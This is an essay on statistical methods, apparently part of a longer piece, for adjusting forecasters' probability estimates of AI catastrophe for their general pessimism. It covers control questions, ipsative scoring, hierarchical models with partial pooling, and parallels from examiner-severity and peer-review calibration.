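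Question order can also affect answers, since someone who has just given one in a million for asteroids may feel that 10% for AI is excessive. The researcher should randomize the order of the hazards so that these effects don't always push the AI answer in the same direction. Vignettes are an exception. King and colleagues recommend asking them in random order after the real question, because otherwise they influence the answer they are supposed to correct.

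A few unlikely good events, such as a cure for all cancers within five years, would also be useful to ask about. A pessimist should give these low probabilities, while someone who avoids tiny numbers will give high ones.

### How many control questions

Averaging over k controls divides the variance of the specific reasons and noise by k, provided that these are unrelated from one control to the next. If r is the correlation between any two controls, the share of the average's variance that comes from the common component is

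**reliability = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]**

Psychologists use the Spearman-Brown formula to work out how long a test should be. If the controls have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the formula gives a reliability of 1.5/2 = 0.75 for three controls and 4/4.5 = 0.89 for eight.

| Correlation between controls | Reliability with 1 control | With 3 | With 8 | Controls needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
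| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 3 |

A reliability of 0.75 still allows large errors for a single person. The earlier forecaster gave 20% for AI, and their control answers average 1.41 above the group's in log-odds. Subtracting 1.41 from the log-odds of their AI estimate lowers it to 6%. If each answer has a standard deviation of 2 and the answers correlate at 0.5, the standard error of that 1.41 with three controls is about 0.82. A rough 95% range for the adjusted figure is then 1% to 24%, which includes the original 20%. With eight controls the range is 2% to 14%. Partial pooling, which pulls a noisy estimate toward the group's average, reduces the typical error but can't supply the information that more controls would.

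The formula also treats the controls as interchangeable. Separate questions about war between the United States and Russia, India and Pakistan, and the two Koreas are not three independent controls, because a person's opinion of deterrence affects the answers to all three. Reliability measures only how precisely the average captures what the controls have in common, so eight questions about dangers that governments manage could have a reliability of 0.9 and still measure Ana's fragility view.

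Finding enough good controls is therefore difficult. There are about seven candidates above, even including climate change and counting asteroids and supervolcanoes separately, and several share causes with AI. Some drug-safety researchers use dozens of controls, 37 in one study and 67 in another, and estimate the spread of the bias from all of them so that they don't rely on any single one. There are not 37 ways for civilization to end that a forecaster could judge separately, so a questionnaire of that length would have to consist mostly of vignettes and everyday risks.

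## Ipsative scoring: comparing each person's AI estimate with their own average

The simplest correction is to average a person's estimates for the control hazards and subtract that average from their AI estimate. Psychologists call the result an ipsative score. Abdi (2022), in *Ipsative Data*, traces the word to the psychologist Raymond Cattell, who coined it in 1944 from the Latin *ipsum*, meaning "self".

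Clemans (1966) explains in *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures* that Cattell distinguished three kinds of score. A raw score depends on no other score, a normative score places a person relative to other people, and an ipsative score places one of a person's scores relative to that person's others. Cattell thought researchers would misread their data less often if they knew which kind they had. Ana's 20% for AI is a raw score. It is ten times Cal's figure, which is a normative comparison, and twice her own figure for nuclear war, which is an ipsative one.

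### The adjusted figures for Ana, Ben and Cal

Ana's three control answers are −2.20, −2.20 and −4.60 in log-odds, with a mean of −3.00. Her AI answer, −1.39, is 1.61 above that mean, so her ipsative score is 1.61. This score measures only how far she rates AI above her other hazards, so it has to be converted back to a probability. Adding the group's control mean, which is −4.58 for these three people, gives Ana adjusted log-odds of −2.97, or 4.9%.

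| | Stated AI figure | Control mean | AI answer minus control mean | After adding −4.58 | Adjusted figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | −3.00 | 1.61 | −2.97 | 4.9% |
| Ben | 20% | −5.37 | 3.98 | −0.60 | 35.5% |
| Cal | 2% | −5.37 | 1.47 | −3.10 | 4.3% |

Ana now looks almost exactly like Cal, as someone who thinks she is anxious would expect. Ben's figure rises from 20% to 35.5%. His control answers are below the group's average, so the method treats him as a cheerful person and raises his AI estimate. That could be right if he dismisses nearly every danger, since his 20% may then understate his reasons for worrying about AI. But if he has no particular disposition and just thinks nuclear war is unlikely, his figure rose only because Ana was in the group. With Cal alone as the baseline, it would have stayed at 20%.

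People who propose this correction usually want to bring high figures down, so they may be tempted to lower Ana's estimate and leave Ben's and Cal's alone. Lowering some estimates without raising others reduces the group's average whatever the data are. Here the average log-odds for AI would fall from the equivalent of 9.8% to 6.0%, entirely because the correction was applied only downward.

### The group's average does not move

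Adjusting everybody leaves the group's average log-odds for AI exactly where it was. Let *a* be a person's AI log-odds, *c* the person's control mean and *C* the average of *c* over the group. The adjusted value is

**a − c + C**

Averaging over people turns *a* into the group's AI average, *A*, and *c* into *C*, so the result is A − C + C = A. In the example, the average is −2.22 (9.8%) both before and after the correction.

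The main limit of ipsative scoring is that it only adjusts people relative to one another, so it can't show whether a whole group is too worried or too relaxed. Suppose that all three forecasters are too gloomy by 2.30, so that their odds are ten times too high for every hazard. Then *a*, *c* and *C* are each 2.30 too high, and so is every adjusted value. This matters most for groups that may share a temperament or a culture, such as people who chose to work on AI risk. A reader could replace *C* with the control mean of an outside group, which could lower everyone's figures, but the size of the drop would depend entirely on which group the reader chose as the standard.

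The correction leaves the average log-odds unchanged, but it can change the median. Here the median falls from 20% to 4.9%, because Ana and Ben were tied at the top and Ana has dropped to just above Cal. If Ben had instead agreed with Cal that AI catastrophe had a 2% chance, the same correction would have raised the median from 2% to 4.3%. Someone who reported only medians could therefore say that correcting for disposition cuts the risk by three-quarters, or that it doubles it, depending on Ben's estimate. In the original example, the plain average of the three percentages also rises slightly, from 14.0% to 14.9%.

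### Other ways of doing the calculation

Subtracting the control mean in log-odds is one of several versions, and the choice between them can matter more than one might guess.

| | Stated | Subtract in log-odds | Same, with AI in the person's mean | Standardize | Subtract in percentage points | Divide | Rank of AI among four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.7% | 15.8% | 8% | highest |
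| Ben | 20% | 35.5% | 26.8% | 36.7% | 22.1% | 80% | highest |
| Cal | 2% | 4.3% | 5.3% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 8% | highest |

Psychologists usually average all of a person's answers, including the one of interest. Clemans calls scores ipsative only if they add up to the same total for everyone, which is true when each person's scores are distances from their own overall mean. But the AI answer makes up a quarter of that mean, so its distance from the mean is only three-quarters of its distance from the average of the other three answers. The drawback is that part of Ben's specific worry about AI counts as disposition, which lowers his figure from 35.5% to 26.8%.

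Standardizing means dividing the distance by the standard deviation of the person's own control answers, so that someone who uses a wide range of numbers doesn't seem to have stronger views than someone who uses a narrow one. It changes little here, because Ana's standard deviation is 1.38 and the others' is 1.33. The table converts back to probabilities using the average of the three, 1.35. But three answers give only a rough estimate of a person's standard deviation, and someone who answered 1% for all three controls would have a standard deviation of zero, which can't be divided by.

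Dividing by the mean is easier to explain to people who dislike logarithms, but it can produce adjusted probabilities above 100%. Ana's control probabilities average 7%, and her AI estimate is 2.9 times that. Ben's average 0.7%, and his AI estimate is 29 times that. Multiplying these ratios by the group's average of 2.8% gives 8% for Ana and 80% for Ben. If Ben had said 30% for AI, his adjusted estimate would be 120%. Dividing log-odds doesn't solve the problem, because a person whose control answers averaged an even chance would have a mean of zero, and the ratio would be undefined.

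Ranking keeps only the order of the estimates. All three forecasters put AI first, so Ben and Cal get the same rank for AI, even though Ben thinks AI is about 20 times as likely as nuclear war to cause a catastrophe and Cal thinks it's twice as likely. Abdi gives the example of two people who rank three occupations in the same order, although one would enjoy all of them and the other would dread them all.

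### Log-odds or percentage points

Ana's figure is 4.9% if the reader subtracts in log-odds and 15.8% if they subtract in percentage points. The same problem arises in real data, with the 2022 XPT medians. Three of the four medians for extinction by 2100 come from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute. The fourth, the experts' figure for nuclear war, comes from a commenter on the Institute's announcement.

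| Extinction by 2100 | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 0.38% (−5.57) | 0.074% (−7.21) |
| Median domain expert | 3% (−3.48) | 0.55% (−5.20) |
| Gap in log-odds | 2.09 | 2.01 |
| Gap in percentage points | 2.62 | 0.48 |

In log-odds, the experts are above the superforecasters by almost the same amount on AI and nuclear war. Using nuclear war as the control therefore removes nearly all of the disagreement about AI, lowering the experts' estimate from 3% to 0.41%, close to the superforecasters' 0.38%. The same subtraction in percentage points lowers the experts' estimate only to about 2.5%, so most of the disagreement remains. From the first result, a reader could conclude that the experts are just more pessimistic in general, and from the second, that they know something about AI.

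Neither conclusion would be safe, because the 3% comes from AI specialists and the 0.55% from nuclear specialists. The example therefore only illustrates the arithmetic. Adjusting real forecasters' estimates would require each person's answers to both questions. The two groups also gave nearly the same estimates for natural extinction, so with that as the control, the AI gap would remain on either scale.

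Log-odds are the better scale if disposition multiplies a person's odds by some factor, and percentage points are better if it adds a fixed amount of probability. A fixed amount seems unlikely for rare events, since someone anxious enough to add ten points to an AI estimate presumably wouldn't add ten points to the chance of an asteroid impact. The example probabilities in the XPT's public survey also lowered the medians for AI and for all causes by nearly the same amount in log-odds but not in percentage points, although that was an effect of question format rather than temperament.

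Even in log-odds, answers about different hazards may not be comparable. Clemans considers equal variances the most essential condition for ipsative scoring, meaning that people's answers should vary by the same amount on every question. Using invented scores for ten students on three measures, he calculated ipsative scores, then recalculated them after doubling the spread of one measure and halving the spread of another. For the measure whose spread he had halved, the new ipsative scores had a correlation of −0.57 with the old ones, so students who had seemed relatively strong on it now tended to seem relatively weak.

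The XPT answers fail this condition. Leaving out zeros, the 95th-percentile estimate of extinction from AI was several hundred thousand times the 5th-percentile one, while for nuclear war the ratio was about 6,000. On the log-odds scale, the AI answers were spread about one and a half times as widely. Suppose that the standard deviation is 3 for AI and 2 for nuclear war, and that a gloomy forecaster is one standard deviation above average on both. Subtracting 2 from 3 leaves 1, so the forecaster still looks especially worried about AI. Multiplying the nuclear distance by 1.5 before subtracting would fix this, but only if disposition causes the wider spread in the AI answers. If the spread is wider because people have more substantive disagreements about AI, the multiplication would also remove some of the differences that come from their reasons.

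### Answers of exactly zero

The log-odds of zero are minus infinity. In the XPT, 7 of 163 answers about extinction from AI were exactly zero (4.3%), as were 10 of 161 answers about nuclear war (6.2%). A zero for AI causes relatively little trouble, because multiplying its odds by any factor leaves it at zero, and the reader can report it separately. A zero for a control hazard is much worse, because it makes the person's control mean minus infinity, and subtracting that turns any nonzero AI estimate into certainty.

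Analysts often replace zeros with a small number, and the choice of number can decide the result. Suppose Cal had answered zero for natural disasters instead of 0.1%. Cal's adjusted AI estimate would be 7% if the reader replaced the zero with one in 10,000, 17% with one in a million, and 95% with one in a quadrillion. Cal said 2% and is the least worried of the three, but the last replacement would make Cal seem almost sure of an AI catastrophe. Ben's and Ana's figures would change too, since Cal's answer is part of the group's control mean.

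Dropping everyone who gave a zero is no better, because it removes some of the least worried forecasters. It is more reasonable to set a floor before looking at the results, for example by treating every answer below one in 100,000 as one in 100,000, and to check later whether other floors give similar figures. The floor should also apply to tiny non-zero answers. The lowest non-zero estimate of extinction from AI in the XPT, about one in 100 billion, would distort an average almost as badly as a zero.

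The reader can also use the median of a person's control answers instead of the mean. Cal's median is 1% whether the natural-disaster answer is 0.1%, one in a million or zero. For the original table, medians give 4.8% for Ana, 35.7% for Ben and 4.3% for Cal, so the results change very little. The median of three answers ignores how extreme the other two are, but that seems a minor drawback compared with having the result depend heavily on one rounded number.

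### Scores that have to add up to zero

Psychologists have long known about the statistical side effects of ipsative scores, which are common in personality testing. In *Traditional scores versus IRT estimates on forced-choice tests*, Hontangas cites Hicks (1970) on the nature of these scores and Johnson, Wood and Blinkhorn (1988), among others, for the advice to compare them only within a person and not to use them to choose between job applicants. Abdi says the current consensus discourages using them for psychological testing except in personal counselling.

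Part of the objection is arithmetical. If a person's scores on *k* questions must add up to zero, a high score on one question forces lower scores on others. The variance of a total that is always zero is itself zero. That variance also equals kV + k(k − 1)Cov, where V is the variance of each score and Cov is the average covariance between two of them. Setting the expression to zero gives an average correlation of

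**Cov / V = −1/(k − 1)**

With four hazards, this is −0.33. Clemans proved that when all the original answers correlate equally, every pair of ipsative scores has a correlation of exactly −1/(k − 1), whether the original correlation was 0 or 0.8. So a test for Heninger's general factor of doom would have to use the raw answers, because subtracting each person's mean makes a group whose fears all rise and fall together look the same as a group whose fears are unrelated.

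Leaving AI out of the person's mean, as in the main calculation for Ana, Ben and Cal, avoids the exact constraint but not the distortion. Suppose disposition doesn't exist and everyone's answers about the four hazards are unrelated. The adjusted AI figure still has the control mean subtracted from it, so its correlation with the control mean is −0.5. People who worry about nuclear war would seem complacent about AI only because their control mean had been subtracted from their AI answer.

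Clemans shows that ipsative scoring can make predictions less accurate. He used six test scores for 129 students who entered the University of Washington in 1953 to predict their grades over two years. The best weighted combination of the raw scores had a correlation of 0.591 with grades. With ipsative scores the correlation was 0.470, lower than for the vocabulary test alone (0.487) or the social studies test alone (0.529). A student who does well on every test will probably get good grades, and subtracting the student's average removes that information. Clemans's formula implies that ipsative scores predict as well as raw scores only when a student's general level adds nothing to the prediction. For catastrophe estimates, the equivalent condition is that a person's general level of worry carries no information about the real danger.

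A researcher could also make the answers ipsative from the start, by asking people which of two catastrophes is likelier instead of how likely each one is. Many personality tests use this forced-choice format because it's harder to fake. *It's All Relative* (Chawota, Speer and colleagues, 2026) compared forced-choice tests with ordinary ones in 49 samples and found that most were only partly ipsative. The more ipsative tests were less valid as measures of personality, but their scores were harder to raise by faking. A forced-choice question about catastrophes would likewise stop people from inflating everything at once, but the answers wouldn't show how likely any of the catastrophes was.

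### The dispute over value surveys

Researchers who study personal values have argued over the same subtraction for years. In the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's surveys, people rate how important goals such as security, achievement and tradition are to them, and some rate everything highly. Researchers usually treat this as a habit in how people use the scale and subtract each person's mean rating, which they call centring. Schwartz considered it "critical to correct for individual differences in use of the response scale", because he thought people act on the trade-offs between their values.

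Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, called it "premature" to routinely centre ratings by subtracting each person's mean, and suggested that the mean might be meaningful. People who rate many values as important may be more guided by values in general, and so have a stronger sense of purpose. They tested this with a survey of 54,673 adults in 29 European countries. A person's mean rating correlated at 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life and at 0.24 with feeling positive about oneself. Centring roughly halved the correlation between valuing self-direction and having a sense of direction, from 0.23 to 0.11.

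Their evidence isn't decisive. Someone who agrees with every statement about values may also agree with every cheerful statement about themselves, which would produce correlations like these even in people with no sense of purpose. The mean rating also correlated with self-rated health, which people rated from very bad to very good rather than by agreeing with a statement, but that correlation was weaker, at 0.14. An earlier study that Borg and Bardi cite supports centring. People with little formal education rated their own personalities, and the five expected traits didn't appear in the raw ratings but appeared clearly once the researchers corrected for each person's mean. Borg and Bardi left open whether researchers should centre.

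Rudnev (2020), in *Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values*, simulated data with known true values and found that both centring the ratings and leaving them uncentred can cause bias. Centring tended to cause more bias when people's specific values were positively correlated with one another or with the common factor. Leaving the ratings uncentred caused more bias when the common factor varied a lot between people compared with the specific values, or when the specific values were negatively correlated. He concluded that no general advice is possible and that researchers need an explicit theory of what the common factor is.

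A similar comparison is possible for AI estimates under the simple log-odds model. Set the variance of each answer to 1. Let *d* be the part that comes from disposition and *f* the part that comes from reasons that apply to every hazard, such as Ana's possible fragility view. If the reader does nothing, the error in a person's AI answer is their disposition, with variance *d*. Subtracting the mean of *k* controls removes the disposition, but it also removes the shared reasons and brings in the controls' own reasons and noise. The subtraction reduces the typical error only if

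**d > f + (1 − d − f)/k**

If there are no shared reasons, disposition must account for more than half of the variance with one control, and more than a quarter with three. If the answers correlate at 0.5, so that d + f = 0.5, then with three controls disposition must account for more than a third of the variance, which is two-thirds of what the answers have in common. With eight controls that share falls to 56%, and it stays above half however many controls are added.

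## Hierarchical models that estimate each forecaster's general level

Subtracting a forecaster's whole control mean assumes that a few answers measure disposition exactly, and that disposition raises the AI answer as much as it raises the others. A hierarchical model makes neither assumption. It gives each person a general level and assumes that these levels follow a distribution across the group, so a researcher can use the whole group's answers to judge how much of one person's high average is likely to be noise.

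### The model

For forecaster i and hazard j, the model is

*log-odds = hazard mean + loading × forecaster intercept + residual*

or, in symbols, **Lᵢⱼ = μⱼ + λⱼθᵢ + εᵢⱼ**.

The hazard mean, μ, is the group's typical answer for that hazard, which the simple model called G. The forecaster intercept, θ, is how far one forecaster's answers lie above or below the group's across all questions. It replaces D, and "intercept" is a more neutral word than "disposition" because it doesn't imply why the answers differ. The loading, λ, is how strongly the intercept affects answers about a hazard. If nuclear war has a loading of 1 and asteroids have a loading of 0.2, a forecaster with an intercept of 2 will typically be 2 above the group on nuclear war and 0.4 above it on asteroids. The residual, ε, is what remains, which consists of the person's specific reasons and noise.

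The model also assumes that intercepts and residuals are normally distributed around zero. The intercepts have variance τ² and the residuals have variance σ². The size of the correction depends on the ratio of τ² to σ².

The AI residual contains a forecaster's specific view of AI. To get the adjusted figure, the researcher subtracts the AI loading times the forecaster's intercept from the stated log-odds, which leaves the hazard mean plus the residual. The residual also contains noise, because one AI answer is not enough to separate a person's reasons from a slip or an odd reading of the question. Winsteps' *Fair average*, a page from the manual of a program for adjusting exam marks, defines a similar quantity as the average mark a candidate would have received if the examiners and tasks had all been average. The adjusted AI figure is likewise the answer a forecaster would have given with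 an average level of disposition, rather than with none.

Researchers fit the model to a table with one row for each forecaster and one column for each hazard. The column averages give the hazard means, and the scatter of people's answers around their own levels gives σ². People's control means vary because their intercepts differ and because averaging k answers leaves some noise, so subtracting σ²/k from the variance of those means gives τ². Loadings come from the correlations, since answers about a hazard with a high loading follow people's general levels closely. Software usually estimates all of this at once. Many researchers use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which generates thousands of possible sets of values for the unknowns, with sets that fit the data better appearing more often. The spread of these sets shows how uncertain each adjusted figure is.

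Doubling every intercept and halving every loading gives the same predictions, so the researcher has to fix the scale before fitting the model. The calculations below do this by setting the loading of every control hazard to 1.

### Partial pooling

Suppose the group is large enough for the hazard means to be well known. A person's mean deviation, d, is the average difference between their k control answers and those means. It equals the person's intercept, θ, plus the average of k residuals, so it measures θ with error variance σ²/k.

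The researcher also knows something about θ before seeing any answers, which is that intercepts cluster around zero with variance τ². The best estimate combines the two pieces of information and weights each by the inverse of its variance, k/σ² for the measurement and 1/τ² for zero:

**estimated θ = d × (k/σ²) / (k/σ² + 1/τ²) = d × k / (k + σ²/τ²)**

With equal variances and three controls, the weight on d is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, which equals the reliability of three controls that correlate at 0.5. With no controls the weight is zero, so the best guess is that the forecaster's general level is average. As the number of controls grows, the weight approaches 1 and the method approaches full subtraction.

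Ana's control answers average −3.00 in log-odds, which is 1.58 above the group's −4.58. Multiplying this difference by 0.75 gives an estimated intercept of 1.18. Subtracting the intercept lowers her AI answer from −1.39 to −2.57, or 7.1%, compared with 4.9% under full subtraction. Ben's answer rises from 20% to 31%, compared with 35.5% under full subtraction, and Cal's rises from 2% to 3.6%.

If the AI question has a loading of 0.5, the adjustment removes half of Ana's intercept and gives an estimate of 12.1%. A loading below 1 is plausible for people who have thought about AI for years and rely less on their general outlook. The loading could also be above 1, since AI catastrophe has no track record to constrain anyone's answer.

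All of these variances and loadings are assumed. Researchers would have to estimate them from real answers, and the results vary a good deal over a reasonable range:

| Residual variance ÷ intercept variance | Correlation between controls | Weight with 3 controls | Ana, AI loading 1 | Ana, AI loading 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 5.5% | 10.8% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 7.1% | 12.1% |
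| 4 | 0.2 | 0.43 | 11.3% | 15.1% |

The estimates can't come from the three fictional forecasters, because their answers are much more consistent than real ones. Ana is above the other two by nearly the same amount on every control, so a model fitted to these three people alone would put the residual variance close to zero and the weight close to 1, which gives 4.9% again.

Pooling only slightly narrows the uncertainty about one person. If the intercepts and residuals each have a variance of 2, a rough 95% range for Ana's adjusted figure is 2% to 23%.

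### Loadings

Loadings are meant to handle hazards like asteroids, where anxiety raised Ana's answer by only 0.5 but her AI answer by 2.4. When the controls have different loadings, the estimate becomes

**estimated θ = Σλⱼdⱼ / (Σλⱼ² + σ²/τ²)**

where dⱼ is the person's deviation on control j. Suppose asteroids are the only control, with a loading of 0.2, and the two variances are equal. Ana's deviation of 0.5 then gives an estimated intercept of 0.2 × 0.5/1.04, or about 0.1, and her AI figure falls only from 20% to 18.5%. A reader might have expected the model to scale the 0.5 up to 2.5. It doesn't, because ordinary scatter in the answers could easily produce a deviation of 0.5 with no help from disposition. Knowing that a control is weak stops it from doing much damage, but doesn't turn it into a good one.

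The researcher estimates the AI loading from the group's answers by plotting everyone's AI log-odds against their estimated intercepts and taking the slope of the best-fitting line. Plotting AI log-odds against the raw control deviations gives a flatter line, because noise in the controls shrinks the slope by a factor equal to the pooling weight. Multiplying this flatter slope by a person's raw deviation therefore gives the same amount to subtract. The method is equivalent to drawing a line through a scatterplot of AI answers against control means and measuring how far each person is above or below it.

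Three forecasters are also too few for this adjustment. Only Ana has a high control mean, so the fitted line passes exactly through her point, with a slope of 0.53. Her AI residual is therefore zero, and her adjusted figure is the group's average, 9.8%, whatever she said about AI. With a hundred forecasters, one person can't pull the line this far. But a larger sample doesn't correct for everything that can steepen the slope, such as a belief that AI will itself cause wars and pandemics.

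### Why the AI answer stays out of the intercept

Software will use all four of Ana's answers to estimate her intercept unless the researcher excludes the one about AI. The problem is clearest with Ben and Cal, who agree on every control and differ by 2.5 on AI. With the AI answer included as a fourth question, the weight is 4/5 and the mean deviation includes a quarter of any specific worry about AI. A fifth of that worry therefore ends up in the intercept, and the correction subtracts it. Ben's adjusted figure becomes 25% and Cal's 4.4%. Their gap shrinks from 2.5 to 2.0, although their answers about other dangers don't suggest that they differ in disposition. With one control instead of three, the correction would subtract a third of the worry.

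A forecaster's AI answer is also evidence about disposition, and under the model's assumptions, including it cuts the typical error in the estimated intercept by about a tenth. But when a forecaster has unusual views about AI, including the answer counts part of those views as disposition, and the adjustment is supposed to preserve them. Using the group's AI answers to set the loading doesn't raise this problem, provided that the group is large.

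### Forecasters who use a narrow range of numbers

Some people's answers differ from the group's in spread as well as level. A fourth forecaster, Dee, says 10% for AI, 5% each for nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and 2% for natural disasters. Full subtraction, with the other three as the group, assumes she is gloomy and lowers her AI figure to 2.9%. But she may just avoid giving small probabilities. In log-odds, her estimate for natural disasters is 0.95 below her estimate for nuclear war, about two-fifths of the group's gap of 2.34.

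A model can allow for this with a second parameter for each person, usually called scale or spread. The group's AI mean is 1.57 above its nuclear mean, so given Dee's spread, her AI answer should be about 0.64 above her nuclear answer, at 9%. She said 10%, so after allowing for her spread, she is slightly more worried about AI than the group is. Converting her answer to the group's spread gives about 12%.

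Dee's spread rests on one comparison. Had she said 1% for natural disasters, her adjusted AI figure would have been 6%. A careful researcher would therefore pool the spreads toward the group's typical value, as with the intercepts. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, describe both kinds of model as common ways to correct reviewers' scores. They warn that there may be too few scores per person to estimate the parameters, and that people's scales are often distorted in more complicated ways. For example, no level or spread can describe Forecaster G, who reports accurately down to 1% and never goes below it.

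*Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (2022) simulated 100 reviewers scoring 100 papers, with three scores per paper and a made-up level and spread for each reviewer. Rescaling each reviewer's scores by their own mean and standard deviation reduced the error considerably, without any information about the reviewers' true levels and spreads. But the simulated reviewers distorted their scores in exactly the form that the correction assumes. *Peer-review under review* (2018) applied a similar correction to real grades for telescope proposals from 1,223 referee sessions at the European Southern Observatory. Equalizing each session's average and spread brought the referees' scales into line but didn't dramatically change the ranking of the proposals.

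### Risk surveys, examiners and conference reviewers

Risk researchers used hierarchical models well before anyone surveyed forecasters about AI. Researchers usually had people rate many hazards on qualities such as how dreadful they were, then compared the hazards' average ratings, which hid the differences between people. Others studied individuals but looked at one hazard at a time. Langford, Marris and colleagues (1999), in *Simultaneous analysis of individual and aggregate responses in psychometric data*, reanalysed two published sets of risk ratings with multilevel (hierarchical) models to study people and hazards together.

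Correcting exam scores for examiner severity is a closer parallel to correcting forecasts for disposition. *Measuring the Impact of Judge Severity on Examination Scores* describes a certification exam in which 217 candidates each prepared 15 microscope slides of tissue and 18 judges graded them. The analysis used a many-facet Rasch model, in which the log-odds of getting one grade rather than the grade below it equal the candidate's ability minus the difficulty of the slide, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of that step in the grading scale. Severity corresponds to the forecaster intercept. The judges' severities ranged from −1.19 to 1.08 even after a three-hour training session in which they agreed on the criteria. Two candidates both scored 64 out of 75, but after correction the one with harsher judges had an estimated ability of 1.67 and the other 0.85.

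Graders' severity also seems to last. In *An Example of Grader Consistency using the Multi-Facet Model*, Lunz found that graders differed from one another but were mostly consistent from one sitting of an exam to the next, though one went from very lenient in the first sitting to significantly more severe in the next two. A similar test for forecasters would compare their intercepts a year or two apart. Stable intercepts would at least rule out passing moods as the explanation.

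The calculation that adjusts for examiners' severity can also be applied to forecasters, but it is harder to justify for them. An exam needs one standard, so fairness requires removing differences in strictness, even if the strict examiner isn't mistaken about anything. Ana's high answers are claims about the world, so moving them toward the group's level makes sense only if the group is nearer the truth or her level has nothing to do with evidence.

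*Rating, Judges and Fairness* explains that examiners' severities are also comparable only if the examiners mark some of the same work, such as benchmark essays, or the organizers assign candidates to them at random. XPT participants met the first condition on the main questions, since they all answered the same ones. People whose estimates come from different interviews, some about pandemics and some about war, do not meet it.

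In *An Empirical Study for the Statistical Adjustment of Rater Bias*, İlhan took real exam ratings that were free of bias toward particular candidates, added such bias, and then applied the many-facet adjustment. The adjustment largely removed the resulting differences in candidates' estimated abilities. This shows that the method can correct a bias of the form it models, but not whether forecasters' dispositions have that form.

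Machine-learning conferences have tried the correction on a larger scale. Cortes and Lawrence chaired the 2014 NeurIPS conference and revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). As chairs, they had modelled each of about 6,000 review scores as the sum of the paper's quality, an offset for the reviewer and a residual. The variances were 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for reviewer offsets and 1.27 for residuals. They removed the offset but kept the residual because they regarded it as the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. The adjusted figure treats the AI residual in the same way.

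The residual variance there was 5.3 times the offset variance, whereas Ana's example assumed the two were equal. If forecasters were like these reviewers, the weight with three controls would be 0.36 and Ana's adjusted figure would be 12%, assuming an AI loading of 1. There is no strong reason to expect forecasters to resemble reviewers, though, and the ratios vary even within one conference. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) fitted the same kind of model to people's ratings of the reviews at NeurIPS 2022. The offset variance was 0.43 to 0.46 times the quality variance, compared with 0.19 in 2014.

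The 2014 conference also sent about 10% of its papers to two separate committees, which makes it possible to test the model. The committees' average calibrated scores correlated at 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence compared this with 0.50, the correlation their variances imply between two single reviewers. But each committee averaged at least three reviews, which should cancel much of the individual opinion, so the same variances imply a correlation of about 0.75 between committees. The reviewers in a committee probably influenced one another, so their residuals weren't independent as the model assumes. XPT participants also revised their forecasts in teams, so their residuals may not be independent either.

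Conference organizers mostly report poor results from normalizing reviewers' scores. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, who chaired the ICML conference in 2012, as saying that he and his colleagues "generally found it significantly harmful". *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (2024) likewise says that several normalization algorithms "have not performed well in practice". Part of the reason is that reviewers see different papers, so someone who happens to get three weak ones looks strict. This problem doesn't arise when forecasters all answer the same questions, but three or four control answers per forecaster are still a small sample, about as many as the papers a reviewer scores.

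### Forecasters whose answers researchers could score

In *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues fitted a version of the same equation to real forecasts from 241 people who had answered nearly all of 133 geopolitical questions in a tournament between 2011 and 2013. Their version allowed questions to become easier as the deadline approached. They hid 30% of the forecasts, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. The full model explained 43% of the variance in the hidden forecasts, while a model with only question effects explained about 15% and one with only forecaster effects about 5%.

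The forecaster effect in Merkle and colleagues' model measures forecasting skill, not general pessimism. They knew what had happened, so they recorded each forecast as the probability the person had given to the actual outcome. A high intercept therefore means that the person is good at forecasting. Researchers can't record AI catastrophe estimates this way without knowing whether the catastrophe will happen. Without that step, a high intercept shows only that the person's estimates tend to be high.

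These studies support the idea of estimating a person's level from few answers with help from the group's answers. Merkle and colleagues estimated some people's ability from ten forecasts and compared the results with estimates from 66 other questions. The model's two sets of estimates correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.48 for average Brier scores, the usual measure. That comparison tests only the model's consistency, but Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, tested a related model against later Brier scores. Its estimates from three years of the tournament predicted people's fourth-year Brier scores better than their earlier Brier scores did.

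Merkle and colleagues' model did a poor job of predicting forecasts of exactly 0 or 1. When they instead sorted the forecasts into five ordered categories, with 0 and 1 as separate categories, the resulting ability estimates correlated at 0.87 with the originals. For catastrophe questions, ordered categories would avoid replacing a zero with an arbitrary small number, but the researcher would need several categories below 1%, because many of the disagreements are there.

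### Cultural consensus models

Anthropologists use cultural consensus theory, which Romney and colleagues introduced in 1986, for questions where the researcher doesn't know the right answers. It starts from the observation that people who know a subject tend to agree about it, because there are more ways to be wrong than right. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) compares the method to writing the answer key for a test and marking it at the same time.

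In the basic calculation, the researcher first measures how closely each pair of people agrees across all the questions and puts the results in a table. The first eigenvector of that table gives each person a competence score, which is higher for people who agree with others who also score highly. The consensus answer is the average of everyone's answers, weighted by these scores, as *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) describes.

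A later version suits probabilities better because answers can be any number between 0 and 1. This version, which *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) takes as its starting point, gives each person a competence, a shift and a scale. The shift plays much the same role as the forecaster intercept, and the scale as the spread parameter. Applied to catastrophes, the model would estimate a consensus probability for each hazard and how far each person's habits move their answers away from it.

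*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) tested a consensus model on sets of questions with known answers, covering state capitals, trivia, the prices of artworks and whether skin lesions were malignant. The model estimated a separate bias for each respondent, such as a tendency to answer "true". As a rule of thumb, the data should have one dominant pattern of agreement, at least three times as strong as the next. Most of the sets met this standard, and the model also performed well on those that did not.

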